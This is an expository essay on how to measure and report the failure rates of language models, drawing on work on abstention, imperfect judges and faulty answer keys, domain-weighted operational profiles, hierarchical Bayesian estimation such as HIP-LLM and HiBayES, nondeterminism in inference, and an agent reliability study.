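Any single score requires a decision about how to count abstentions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) instead recommends stating both coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Here, coverage is 80% and risk is 19%.

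The hallucination rate, another common figure, is easy to mistake for a failure probability. Jackson and colleagues define it as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, which gives 3 out of 8, or 38%. If the model correctly answered the four questions it had declined, the rate would rise to 3 out of 4, or 75%, even though it made no more mistakes.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. A model that receives an unreliable document should abstain, and any answer counts as a failure, even one that matches the answer key. An engineer would treat a chip that happened to work outside its rated voltage in much the same way.

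### Abstention against error

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, showed why it matters to count abstentions separately. They sorted the answers of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families into correct, avoidant and incorrect, on tasks that ranged from addition to geography. Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than the raw versions. They also avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models also did not reliably avoid more questions as the questions got harder.

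Zhou and colleagues then asked people to label outputs as correct, avoidant or incorrect, with an option for "unsure". Participants often accepted wrong answers, and the risk of this was low only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, and the models date from 2020 to 2023, before models commonly wrote out long reasoning. Although those models are now outdated, the results are still a reason for caution about using people to judge outputs.

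In late 2025, models still often gave wrong answers when they could have declined. Jackson and colleagues told 36 models to answer only if confident, and only three gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 81%, so it got about half of all the questions wrong.

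Accuracy has since risen a great deal, but the trade-off persists. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. The newer model is better under the first criterion in the table and worse under the second. On the benchmark's own index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the two models are level. Claude Opus 5 also answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor, and The Decoder reports a hallucination rate of 50%, up 14 points.

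Other developers have struck a different balance. In the standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised question set, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of just 4%. Its sibling Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong. A buyer who counts every unanswered question as a failure should prefer Fable 5.1, at 32% against 41%, while one who counts only wrong answers should prefer Carbon by a factor of more than four. (Like those of other deliberately hard benchmarks, these are not failure rates in ordinary use.)

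A low rate of wrong answers may also come from a general tendency to abstain rather than from a model's ability to recognize questions it can't answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models, mostly small open ones, on concepts that don't exist. Those that abstained more on these concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

### The judge as an instrument

A judging procedure makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of good outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags p × Se real failures and (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) good outputs, so the observed rate is

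q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Take a model that fails once in a thousand demands and a judge that catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. Then

q = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.011, or about 1.1%

If a model fails on 0.1% of its outputs, and a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs, then 100,000 outputs would produce 100 real failures and 999 false alarms. The observed failure rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A model with a true rate of 1% would show an observed rate of 2.0%, so a tenfold difference in reliability would look less than twofold. Missed failures matter much less here. If the judge caught only 80% of failures, the first model's observed rate would still be about 1.1%.

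Solving the equation for p gives a correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula gives the correct rate of 0.1% with the figures above, but it can fail in practice. If Se and Sp add up to 1, the judge flags good and bad outputs equally often, and the formula divides by zero. If the observed rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate, the estimate is negative. For example, an observed rate of 0.9% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 1% give a "true" rate of about −0.1%.

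A more common problem is that nobody knows the false-alarm rate exactly. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 outputs known to be good. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is then about 0.5% to 1.8%. With an observed failure rate of 1.1%, the formula gives a corrected rate anywhere from below zero to 0.6%. The formula also assumes that Se and Sp are the same in the test as in the audit. One open question Zhao lists is when testers can share estimates of judge error across languages or groups of users.

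### Faulty answer keys

Many benchmarks avoid human or model judges by comparing outputs with a stored key, but the keys are often wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited tau-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy, and listed errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one task, a customer complains about a delay and the key requires a $150 certificate, although the policy allows compensation only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. In another, three actions can come in several valid orders, but the key accepts only one.

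The instructions were also vague in 31 of the 50 tasks, for example telling the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these problems together capped airline scores at roughly 70%. After they corrected the keys and filled out the instructions, the scores changed as follows.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected tasks |
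|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first, and its apparent failure rate fell from 55% to 21%. Some of the improvement comes from clearer instructions rather than better keys, and running 50 tasks three times leaves several points of noise. Even so, the gains range from 9 to 34 points. That spread is a problem for the correction formula because it suggests that the same faulty test has a different false-alarm rate for each model, so a correction worked out on one model can't safely be applied to another.

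Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned fifteen older benchmarks that many researchers considered solved. They gave every question to several models, inspected by hand each question that any model got wrong, and corrected the answer key or dropped the question where either was faulty. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on 300 school word problems from SVAMP, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on 300 similar problems from GSM8K. Bad questions and labels had therefore caused about three-quarters of the apparent errors on SVAMP and about half on GSM8K.

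The remaining errors were real ones that the noise had hidden. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats, got exactly 737 buses, and rounded up to 738. It did this 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. All the models tested are from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts are out of date, but the models did not cause the faults in the answer keys. The method finds only some of these faults, because it misses any bad question on which every model agrees with the key.

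Even careful annotation can leave or introduce errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found widespread errors in a database-query benchmark even though its makers had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels for 100 mathematics questions with another team's expert relabelling. The two sets differed on one question, where an expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

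### Models as judges

Grading free-form answers at scale often requires a model judge. Jackson and colleagues graded answers with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried. Agreement with people is a sensible test, but a datasheet would need to list separately, for each kind of question, how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

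Model judges also have known biases. Zhao mentions preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position, and the judge's own output. The usual remedy is to use several judges. Artificial Analysis, for example, has a panel of three grade each piece of work in its version of a legal benchmark. A panel removes errors that its members make independently, but if they share a bias, their agreement will look like accuracy.

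*Taxi* (2026) gives an idea of how often models make the same errors. Four models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek judged whether each of 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws was real. All four were wrong on 574 of them, or 21%. If each had erred independently at its own rate, all four would have been wrong on about 120. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single code repository, but the ratio was about the same without it, with 309 shared errors against an expected 65. Some warnings are harder than others, which would produce shared errors even without shared bias, but the cause makes no difference to someone relying on a unanimous panel. The 21% should not be taken as typical, because the task was unusually hard for these models. The figure of 120 implies that each was wrong on nearly half the warnings.

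Shared errors are especially harmful when the judge resembles the model under test. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers on the hardest questions, possibly because their training data overlap. A judge that makes the same error as the model will pass the wrong answer. Its sensitivity is then lowest on the failures the model is most prone to, and an audit made up of easier mistakes won't reveal this.

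### How small a rate a judge can support

As a rough rule, a judge cannot be used to measure a failure rate smaller than the uncertainty in its own false-alarm rate. If a judge wrongly flags about 1% of good outputs, auditing 1,000 good outputs measures that false-alarm rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, and auditing 10,000 measures it to within about 0.2. To measure a true failure rate of 0.1%, testers would need to audit nearly 40,000 good outputs just to reduce the uncertainty to 0.1 percentage points, which is still as large as the failure rate itself.

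Having people check everything the judge flags takes much less work. In the example of 100,000 outputs, they would read 1,099 and discard 999 as false alarms. Apart from the reviewers' own mistakes, the remaining error would then come from failures that the judge passed. Testers can estimate the judge's sensitivity from known failures, but somebody has already noticed those, so the estimate is probably too high.

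Testers can directly check a model judge for missed failures by reading a random sample of the outputs it passed. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the passed outputs are failures. But if they read 3,000 random outputs from the tested model and found no failures, they could be equally confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of outputs, without using a judge. A model judge therefore saves labour only to the extent that testers already trust its sensitivity, the share of failures it catches.

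Rules that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right, can support claims of far lower failure rates, as long as the answer key is correct. Vendrow and colleagues found no faulty questions in two of the three sets of logic puzzles they examined, where a program had generated the answers. If a model with a 1% false-alarm rate grades open-ended advice and a thousand outputs are audited, there is little evidence for a claimed failure rate much below 0.5% unless people have checked the flagged outputs and a large sample of those that passed.

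## Error rates by domain and pattern of use

A chip's failure rate means little unless the temperature is also stated. With the activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts used in the life test earlier, the Arrhenius equation gives a failure rate at 85°C about 26 times the rate at 40°C, so a buyer who knows one rate can calculate the other. A language model's failure rate also varies a great deal with the conditions of use, but no known equation converts a rate from one condition to another.

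### What takes the place of temperature

A language model's error rate depends on operating conditions such as the subject of the question, the language, the length of the input and the difficulty of the task. It also depends on access to tools, but a search tool or a calculator is part of the service configuration, so adding one is more like switching to a different component than running the same component in hotter conditions.

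Most of these conditions, such as whether a question is about law or medicine, aren't quantities. Length can be counted in tokens, but a long contract and a long chat require a model to do different things.

Difficulty looks like the best candidate for a scale, but it is hard to define without circularity. An engineer can measure temperature before any chip has failed, whereas testers often find out which questions are hard by seeing which ones models get wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, describes safety tests built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. When Artificial Analysis revised its AA-Omniscience benchmark in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

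A conversion law would also have to hold for more than one model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports results that allow a rough check. It covers four models on two reading tests, BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. If moving from BoolQ to RACE-H worked like a rise in a component's temperature, every model's failure rate should grow by a similar factor.

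| Model | Failures on BoolQ | Failures on RACE-H | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 11.7% | 14.1% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 16.0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.0% | 18.0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 44.8% | 4.9 |

On the two programming tests, GPT-4o failed more often on data-science problems than on basic Python tasks, while the other three models failed less often. Engineers can estimate an activation energy for one failure mechanism and reuse it for other chips that fail in the same way. No comparable figure is available for language models, because the change in one model's failure rate between two subjects poorly predicts the change in another's.

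### The profile-weighted sum

Without a conversion law, testers have to measure each condition separately and then combine the results. The formula for doing so follows from the one given earlier for a model that samples its answers, p = Σ P(d) × q(d), where P(d) is the share of demands that consist of input d and q(d) is the chance of failure on it. Nobody can list every possible input, so testers sort inputs into domains. The weight of domain i is the share of demands that fall into it:

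w_i = Σ P(d), summed over the inputs in domain i

The failure rate within the domain is the average of q(d) over those inputs, each counted as often as it occurs there:

p_i = Σ [P(d) / w_i] × q(d), summed over the same inputs

Multiplying p_i by w_i cancels the division, and adding up all the domains brings back the original sum:

p = Σ w_i × p_i

The weights w_i are the operational profile by domain. The formula is exact, but p_i depends on both the model and the mix of demands within the domain. Two law firms that send only legal questions can have different failure rates if one handles tax and the other immigration.

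For example, GPT-4o (a model from 2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have the following success rates on three mixes of questions from the two reading tests.

| Share of BoolQ and RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 50% and 50% | 73% | 87% |
| 10% and 90% | 59% | 85% |

GPT-4o's failure probability more than triples between the top row and the bottom one, from 13% to 41%, with no change to the model. The choice of model can also depend on the mix of questions. GPT-4o is slightly better on BoolQ and much worse on RACE-H, so it is the better choice only if at least 97% of a user's questions are of the BoolQ kind.

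GPT-4o's result on RACE-H needs some caution because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rank it last of the four models overall in their table but second in their text. The calculation is the same whatever the true score is. Without GPT-4o, the factors in the earlier table still range from 1.2 to 1.6.

### How HIP-LLM estimates the sum

The weighted sum would be simple to calculate if every domain had thousands of test questions. In practice, some domains have few, and a buyer may also have earlier experience worth including. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a method for this situation called HIP-LLM, where HIP stands for hierarchical imprecise probability.

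The method arranges tasks in a hierarchy, with the whole model at the top, broad domains such as coding and reasoning below it, and subdomains such as the two reading tests at the bottom. The data for each subdomain are the number of successes, C, in N tests.

The next step is partial pooling, which lets subdomains in the same domain share information. HIP-LLM assumes that their success rates cluster around a domain average μ, with a strength ν that works like a number of extra test results. For given values of μ and ν, the best estimate for a subdomain is

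(C + μν) / (N + ν)

Suppose the domain average is 85% and the strength is 30. A subdomain with 6 successes in 10 tests gets an estimate of (6 + 25.5) / 40, or 79%. With 600 successes in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 61%, because the subdomain's own tests far outnumber the 30 that the domain average counts for. Pooling keeps a few unlucky results from making the estimate alarmingly low. But if the subdomain's true success rate is 60%, pooling hides the problem until more data arrive.

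HIP-LLM also estimates μ and ν from the data, which requires a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before the test. Assessors can rarely justify one exact prior, so HIP-LLM accepts a set of them. An assessor might believe that the success rate in reasoning is between 80% and 90%, and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. The method repeats the calculation for many priors in the set and reports the range of answers, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call an envelope.

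The paper illustrates the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses, and a set of priors whose two parameters each run from 1 to 3. Depending on the prior, the estimated chance of heads ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out some of the parameter combinations. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, every prior in the set gives an estimate within about 0.002 of 0.30. A wide range of estimates across the priors is therefore a sign that the answer still depends on opinion.

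Finally, HIP-LLM draws random values for the subdomain rates and uses the profile's weights to combine them into domain rates, then into a rate for the whole model. The weights can be fixed numbers, or distributions if the assessor is unsure how people will use the model. The method can also report the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure, which is (1 − p)^n if the failure probability per task, p, is known. With the two mixes above, GPT-4o's chance of completing ten tasks in a row is 26% for one and 0.5% for the other.

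### Independence and the experiments

HIP-LLM makes two independence assumptions. One is that domains are independent, so failures in coding do not change the estimate for law. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend this by arguing that coding and law rely on different skills and training data. But a weakness with long documents or a fault in the serving software would affect both, making the interval for the overall rate too narrow. They suggest that an assessor who doubts the assumption can place the two domains under a common parent, so that data from each informs the estimate for the other.

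The method also assumes that, for a given success rate, each task succeeds or fails independently of the others. To make this reasonable, they reset the conversation between tasks and exclude long conversations and agents that carry memory from task to task. In one check, they asked BoolQ questions in a single session that grew to about 200 kilobytes of text, but they modeled the effect of memory by raising the assumed BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%. This shows how a change in one rate affects the total, but it doesn't test what happens when failures cluster.

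The comparison of HIP-LLM with other methods uses simulated data with a known true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tests and the correct profile, the estimate from a simple model with no hierarchy and no prior knowledge was off by 0.8 percentage points. HIP-LLM's was off by between 0.4 and 1.2 points, depending on the prior. All the methods' 90% intervals were at least five points wide, so these differences mean little. With 19,000 tests, two of HIP-LLM's three results can't be correct as printed, because the median lies outside the interval. The experiments show how the method works, but not that it is more accurate than simpler ones. Its main advantage is that it keeps test results separate from assumptions about use, so a buyer can replace the profile without repeating the tests.

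### HiBayES and its hidden profile

HIP-LLM builds on *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a method from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. *HiBayES* also uses a hierarchy and partial pooling, partly because agent tests have become so expensive that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. It is intended to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

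HiBayES uses a single prior, while HIP-LLM uses a set of priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the HiBayES prior non-informative, which isn't quite fair because Luettgau and colleagues recommend mildly informative priors and argue against treating every success rate as equally likely. A more important difference for a buyer is that HiBayES has no explicit operational profile.

In a worked example by Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The plain average over all the questions is 78%. Luettgau and colleagues consider that an overestimate because there were more reasoning questions than coding questions. They prefer the HiBayES figure, which is midway between the scores for the two domains, as "one would intuitively expect".

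The plain average is right for someone whose questions are 84% reasoning, and the equally weighted average, about 66%, is right for someone who divides their questions equally between the domains. A programmer whose questions are 90% coding would see a success rate of 51%. Equal weighting is a sensible way to correct for the size of the test sets when comparing models, but it is no more realistic than the original weighting unless someone's use happens to match it.

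The case for hierarchical statistics does not depend on this point. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the American standards agency, compared a similar family of statistical models with simpler estimates. Well-specified models gave accuracy figures similar to those from the simpler estimates and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, but they required more assumptions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods which ignore the hierarchy give biased estimates and can make AI models appear to differ when they don't.

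### Whether a supplier can publish one figure for everyone

Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a particular version of a service together with a particular population of users, not of a language model alone. Populations differ in their mix of tasks. Users also differ in what they require, so one may accept an answer that another would count as a failure, and the people who grade a test may not resemble the service's users. Users also word the same request differently, which can change the answer.

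A supplier could reply that chip makers serve customers with very different needs and still publish one figure at one reference temperature. Many small firms have no usage records to build a profile from, and a general figure is better than none. Some purposes require the average over all users, for instance when a regulator wants to know how many failures a service causes in total.

The comparison with chips fails because the chip buyer can convert the published figure to another temperature and the model buyer can't convert it to another profile. How much this matters depends on the model. If two users have the same failure rate within each domain, their overall failure probabilities can differ by at most

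(share of demands that differ) × (highest domain rate − lowest domain rate)

where the first term is the share of one user's demands that would have to move to other domains to match the other user's profile. Between the 90/10 and 10/90 mixes that share is 80%. For GPT-4o the gap between domain rates is 35.7 points, so the two users differ by about 29 points. For Sonnet 4.5 the gap is 6 points and the users differ by about 5.

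Zhao is therefore right about the definition, but a general figure can still be good enough for a model whose error rates are similar across domains. A buyer can only know this if the supplier publishes the rate for each domain. Small absolute gaps can also be misleading when failures are rare. Rates of 0.1% and 1% differ by less than a percentage point, but a user working in the second domain would see failures ten times as often.

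If a supplier published an error rate for each domain, buyers could weight the rates to match their own use. This would answer much of Zhao's objection, but buyers could still differ in their requirements and in their mix of uses within a domain. Zhao also co-wrote the HIP-LLM paper, so the two works do not support the idea independently. Zhao presents the wider framework as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated as a whole.

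### Figures for current models

Independent testers have found clear differences between domains. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, no model was best in all six of its domains (business; law; health; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics). Models from three laboratories shared the lead, and Artificial Analysis advises choosing a model by intended use instead of general performance.

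For the models of autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis shows domain results as net scores (correct answers minus incorrect ones) on a colour scale from the worst model to the best in each domain. This is useful for choosing between models, but a net score does not show the failure rate, because a model with 60% right and 20% wrong has the same net score as one with 40% right and none wrong.

OpenAI's results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations graded against criteria that doctors wrote, show how much a score can vary within one domain. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, scored 57.0 out of 100 on the full set and 33.1 on the hard version, after adjustment for answer length. These scores are also not failure rates, because the model earns points on many criteria in each conversation, with no stated threshold for success.

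The same system card also contains figures much closer to component reliability data. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and automatically graded the new replies for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI forecasts the following rates.

| Type of forbidden content | Forecast violations per 100,000 turns |
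|---|---|
| Harassment | 8.6 |
| Mental health | about 20 |
| Sexual content | about 70 |

These rates cover only one kind of failure, and a wrong answer to a tax question would not appear in them. But they have a defined unit, a named model and a profile based on real use. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and compared the result with what had happened. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, far smaller than the errors in the handbook predictions for military equipment described earlier. The test was easier, however, because the simulated model was already in service. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

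OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic grader may be imprecise for rare behaviour. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 replies would exceed the figure for harassment.

A buyer with a different profile also can't use these rates directly. Each one is a share of all ChatGPT turns, so it combines how often a subject comes up with how often the model fails on it. In the notation above, OpenAI has published the product w_i × p_i, not p_i alone. Suppose all the mental-health violations occur in conversations about mental health. If those conversations make up 1% of turns, the model fails on 2% of those turns; if they make up 5%, it fails on 0.4%. A counselling service, where nearly every turn is about mental health, would need to know which failure rate applies.

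### Usage data and thin slices

In principle, a company can build a profile from its own records by sorting requests into categories, counting them, and repeating the count as users' habits change. Zhao warns that such records are often incomplete, because some groups of users are small, privacy rules limit what the company may examine, and feedback comes only from those who choose to give it. OpenAI's forecast has similar gaps. It covers only users who let the company use their data to improve models, and it leaves out conversations with images or other media.

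A buyer without records could start from the published studies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues regard OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive source, and also mention Clio, Anthropic's system for collecting usage statistics while protecting privacy. They used neither as a profile in their own experiments, where the weights follow the sizes of the test sets. Matching the usage categories to the test categories can be difficult. For example, a study might report how often people ask for summaries, but AA-Omniscience has no domain for summarising. The average user of a public chatbot may also be very different from a particular bank's customers.

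Finer categories would bring the profile closer to a buyer's real use, but each would contain fewer test questions. The table gives the average number of questions per category for four tests that Artificial Analysis runs or has run. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate for a model that answered every question in the category correctly.

| Test | Size | Categories | Average per category | Failure rate not ruled out |
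|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12,000 questions | 14 | 857 | 0.3% |
| AA-Omniscience, original version | 6,000 questions | 42 | 143 | 2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer work) | 66 tasks | 7 | 9 | 28% |
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal work) | 120 tasks | 24 | 5 | 45% |

The tests closest to real professional work have the fewest tasks, so a law firm estimating a failure rate for its own practice area would have about five results to use. Combining conditions makes the shortage worse. Dividing the original AA-Omniscience questions by topic, ten languages and three lengths of input would leave fewer than five questions in each of 1,260 categories.

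The estimated failure rate is more precise for a buyer whose demands are spread widely, because the estimation errors in individual categories partly cancel out. With a true failure rate of 20% in every topic and equal weights, 6,000 questions give the overall rate to within about one percentage point. If 80% of a buyer's demands fall into a single topic, the same test gives that buyer's rate only to within about five points. Partial pooling can narrow this margin if the topic's failure rate is similar to those of related topics. If the test left out a subject or language, reweighting cannot help, so the buyer has to collect new data.

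## Stability across repeated runs and rewordings

A failure rate for a domain is an average over many tasks, so a user can't use it to predict what will happen when the same task comes up again. Suppose two models each get 90% of tasks right. The first always fails the same tenth of the tasks, while the second has a one in ten chance of failing any task on each attempt. If each model attempts every task five times, the first passes all five attempts on 90% of the tasks, and the second does so on only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of them.

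A language model may fail a task on one run and pass it on another, and rewording the task may also change the result. Component datasheets rarely need an entry for this variation, because a chip that has failed normally stays failed. Bits flipped by radiation are an exception.

### Measures of repeatability

Two common measures are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Testers usually make more than k attempts and estimate both from the results. If a model succeeds on c of n attempts, the formulas that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, use are equivalent to

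pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With five successes in six attempts, pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts include a success. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

The first measure suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests, while the second suits a service whose output nobody checks.

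Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University use a third measure, outcome consistency. They run each task several times, calculate the share of runs that succeed (p̂), and average (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed.

| Measure | Model that fails the same tenth of tasks | Model that fails every task one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
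| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

The difference between the two models lies in where the variance comes from. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model with average success rate a has a total variance of a(1 − a), here 0.09. It splits into two parts:

a(1 − a) = variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) within tasks

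where p is the model's success rate on one task. For the first model all of the 0.09 lies between tasks, and for the second all of it lies within them. Outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the within-task part, which gives 0.64 for the second model.

Running each task only a few times makes a model look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, the second model would score about 0.71 on average, because many of its tasks would pass all five times by luck. The share of pairs of attempts at the same task that end differently is a simpler measure and doesn't have this bias. It is zero for the first model and 18% for the second.

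### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Most services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). When Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

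The order of additions changes because a server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is, even though it contains nothing from other users' requests. A common explanation is that parallel processors may finish in an unpredictable order, but when the company repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip, it got the same result to the last bit.

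The rounding differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, because the last digit can then determine which one ranks first. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too. At temperatures above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. The effect on test scores can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

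The remedy is to rewrite the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte report the company's trial, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs before the change and a single output after it. The change makes the service slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, whose overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need exact repeatability. For temperatures above zero, the operator must also fix the seed of the random number generator, because sampling and rounding are separate sources of variation (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

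Exact repeatability makes it much easier to reproduce a failure and find its cause. But determinism does not imply reliability, despite the conclusion in the slides that the change can make models "fully deterministic and reliable". If the model that fails every task one time in ten has its seed fixed for each task, so that it always draws the same answer, it will fail about a tenth of the tasks every time and never fail the rest. Its outcome consistency rises from 0.64 to 1, but its failure probability stays at 10%, and retrying no longer helps. The repeatability is also limited, because different hardware, a new software version or one changed word in the prompt can still change the answer.

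### The Princeton study

The Princeton study is the largest attempt to measure repeatability alongside related properties. The version that Rabanser and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents that could take actions with tools.

Rabanser and colleagues took tasks from two benchmarks. They used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, which require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used tau-bench, the customer-service test with the faulty answer keys, but only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. To test the agents under changed conditions, the researchers had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tool calls fail at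 random with a probability of 20%, and altered the tools' field names and date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

From the results they calculated twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1, with higher values better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all pass or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by type | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
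| Consistency | Trajectory, by order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and tool use are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered formats, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded tasks, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
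| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out so that good averages could not hide a rare but severe violation.

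Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that the overall score rose only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose a great deal. The score improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

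Most agents still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many still did worse when the task was reworded. Agents' stated confidence had come closer to their actual success rates, especially in Anthropic's models. Knowing an agent's average success rate is less useful than knowing which tasks it has failed, but on tau-bench most agents' confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. Newer models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

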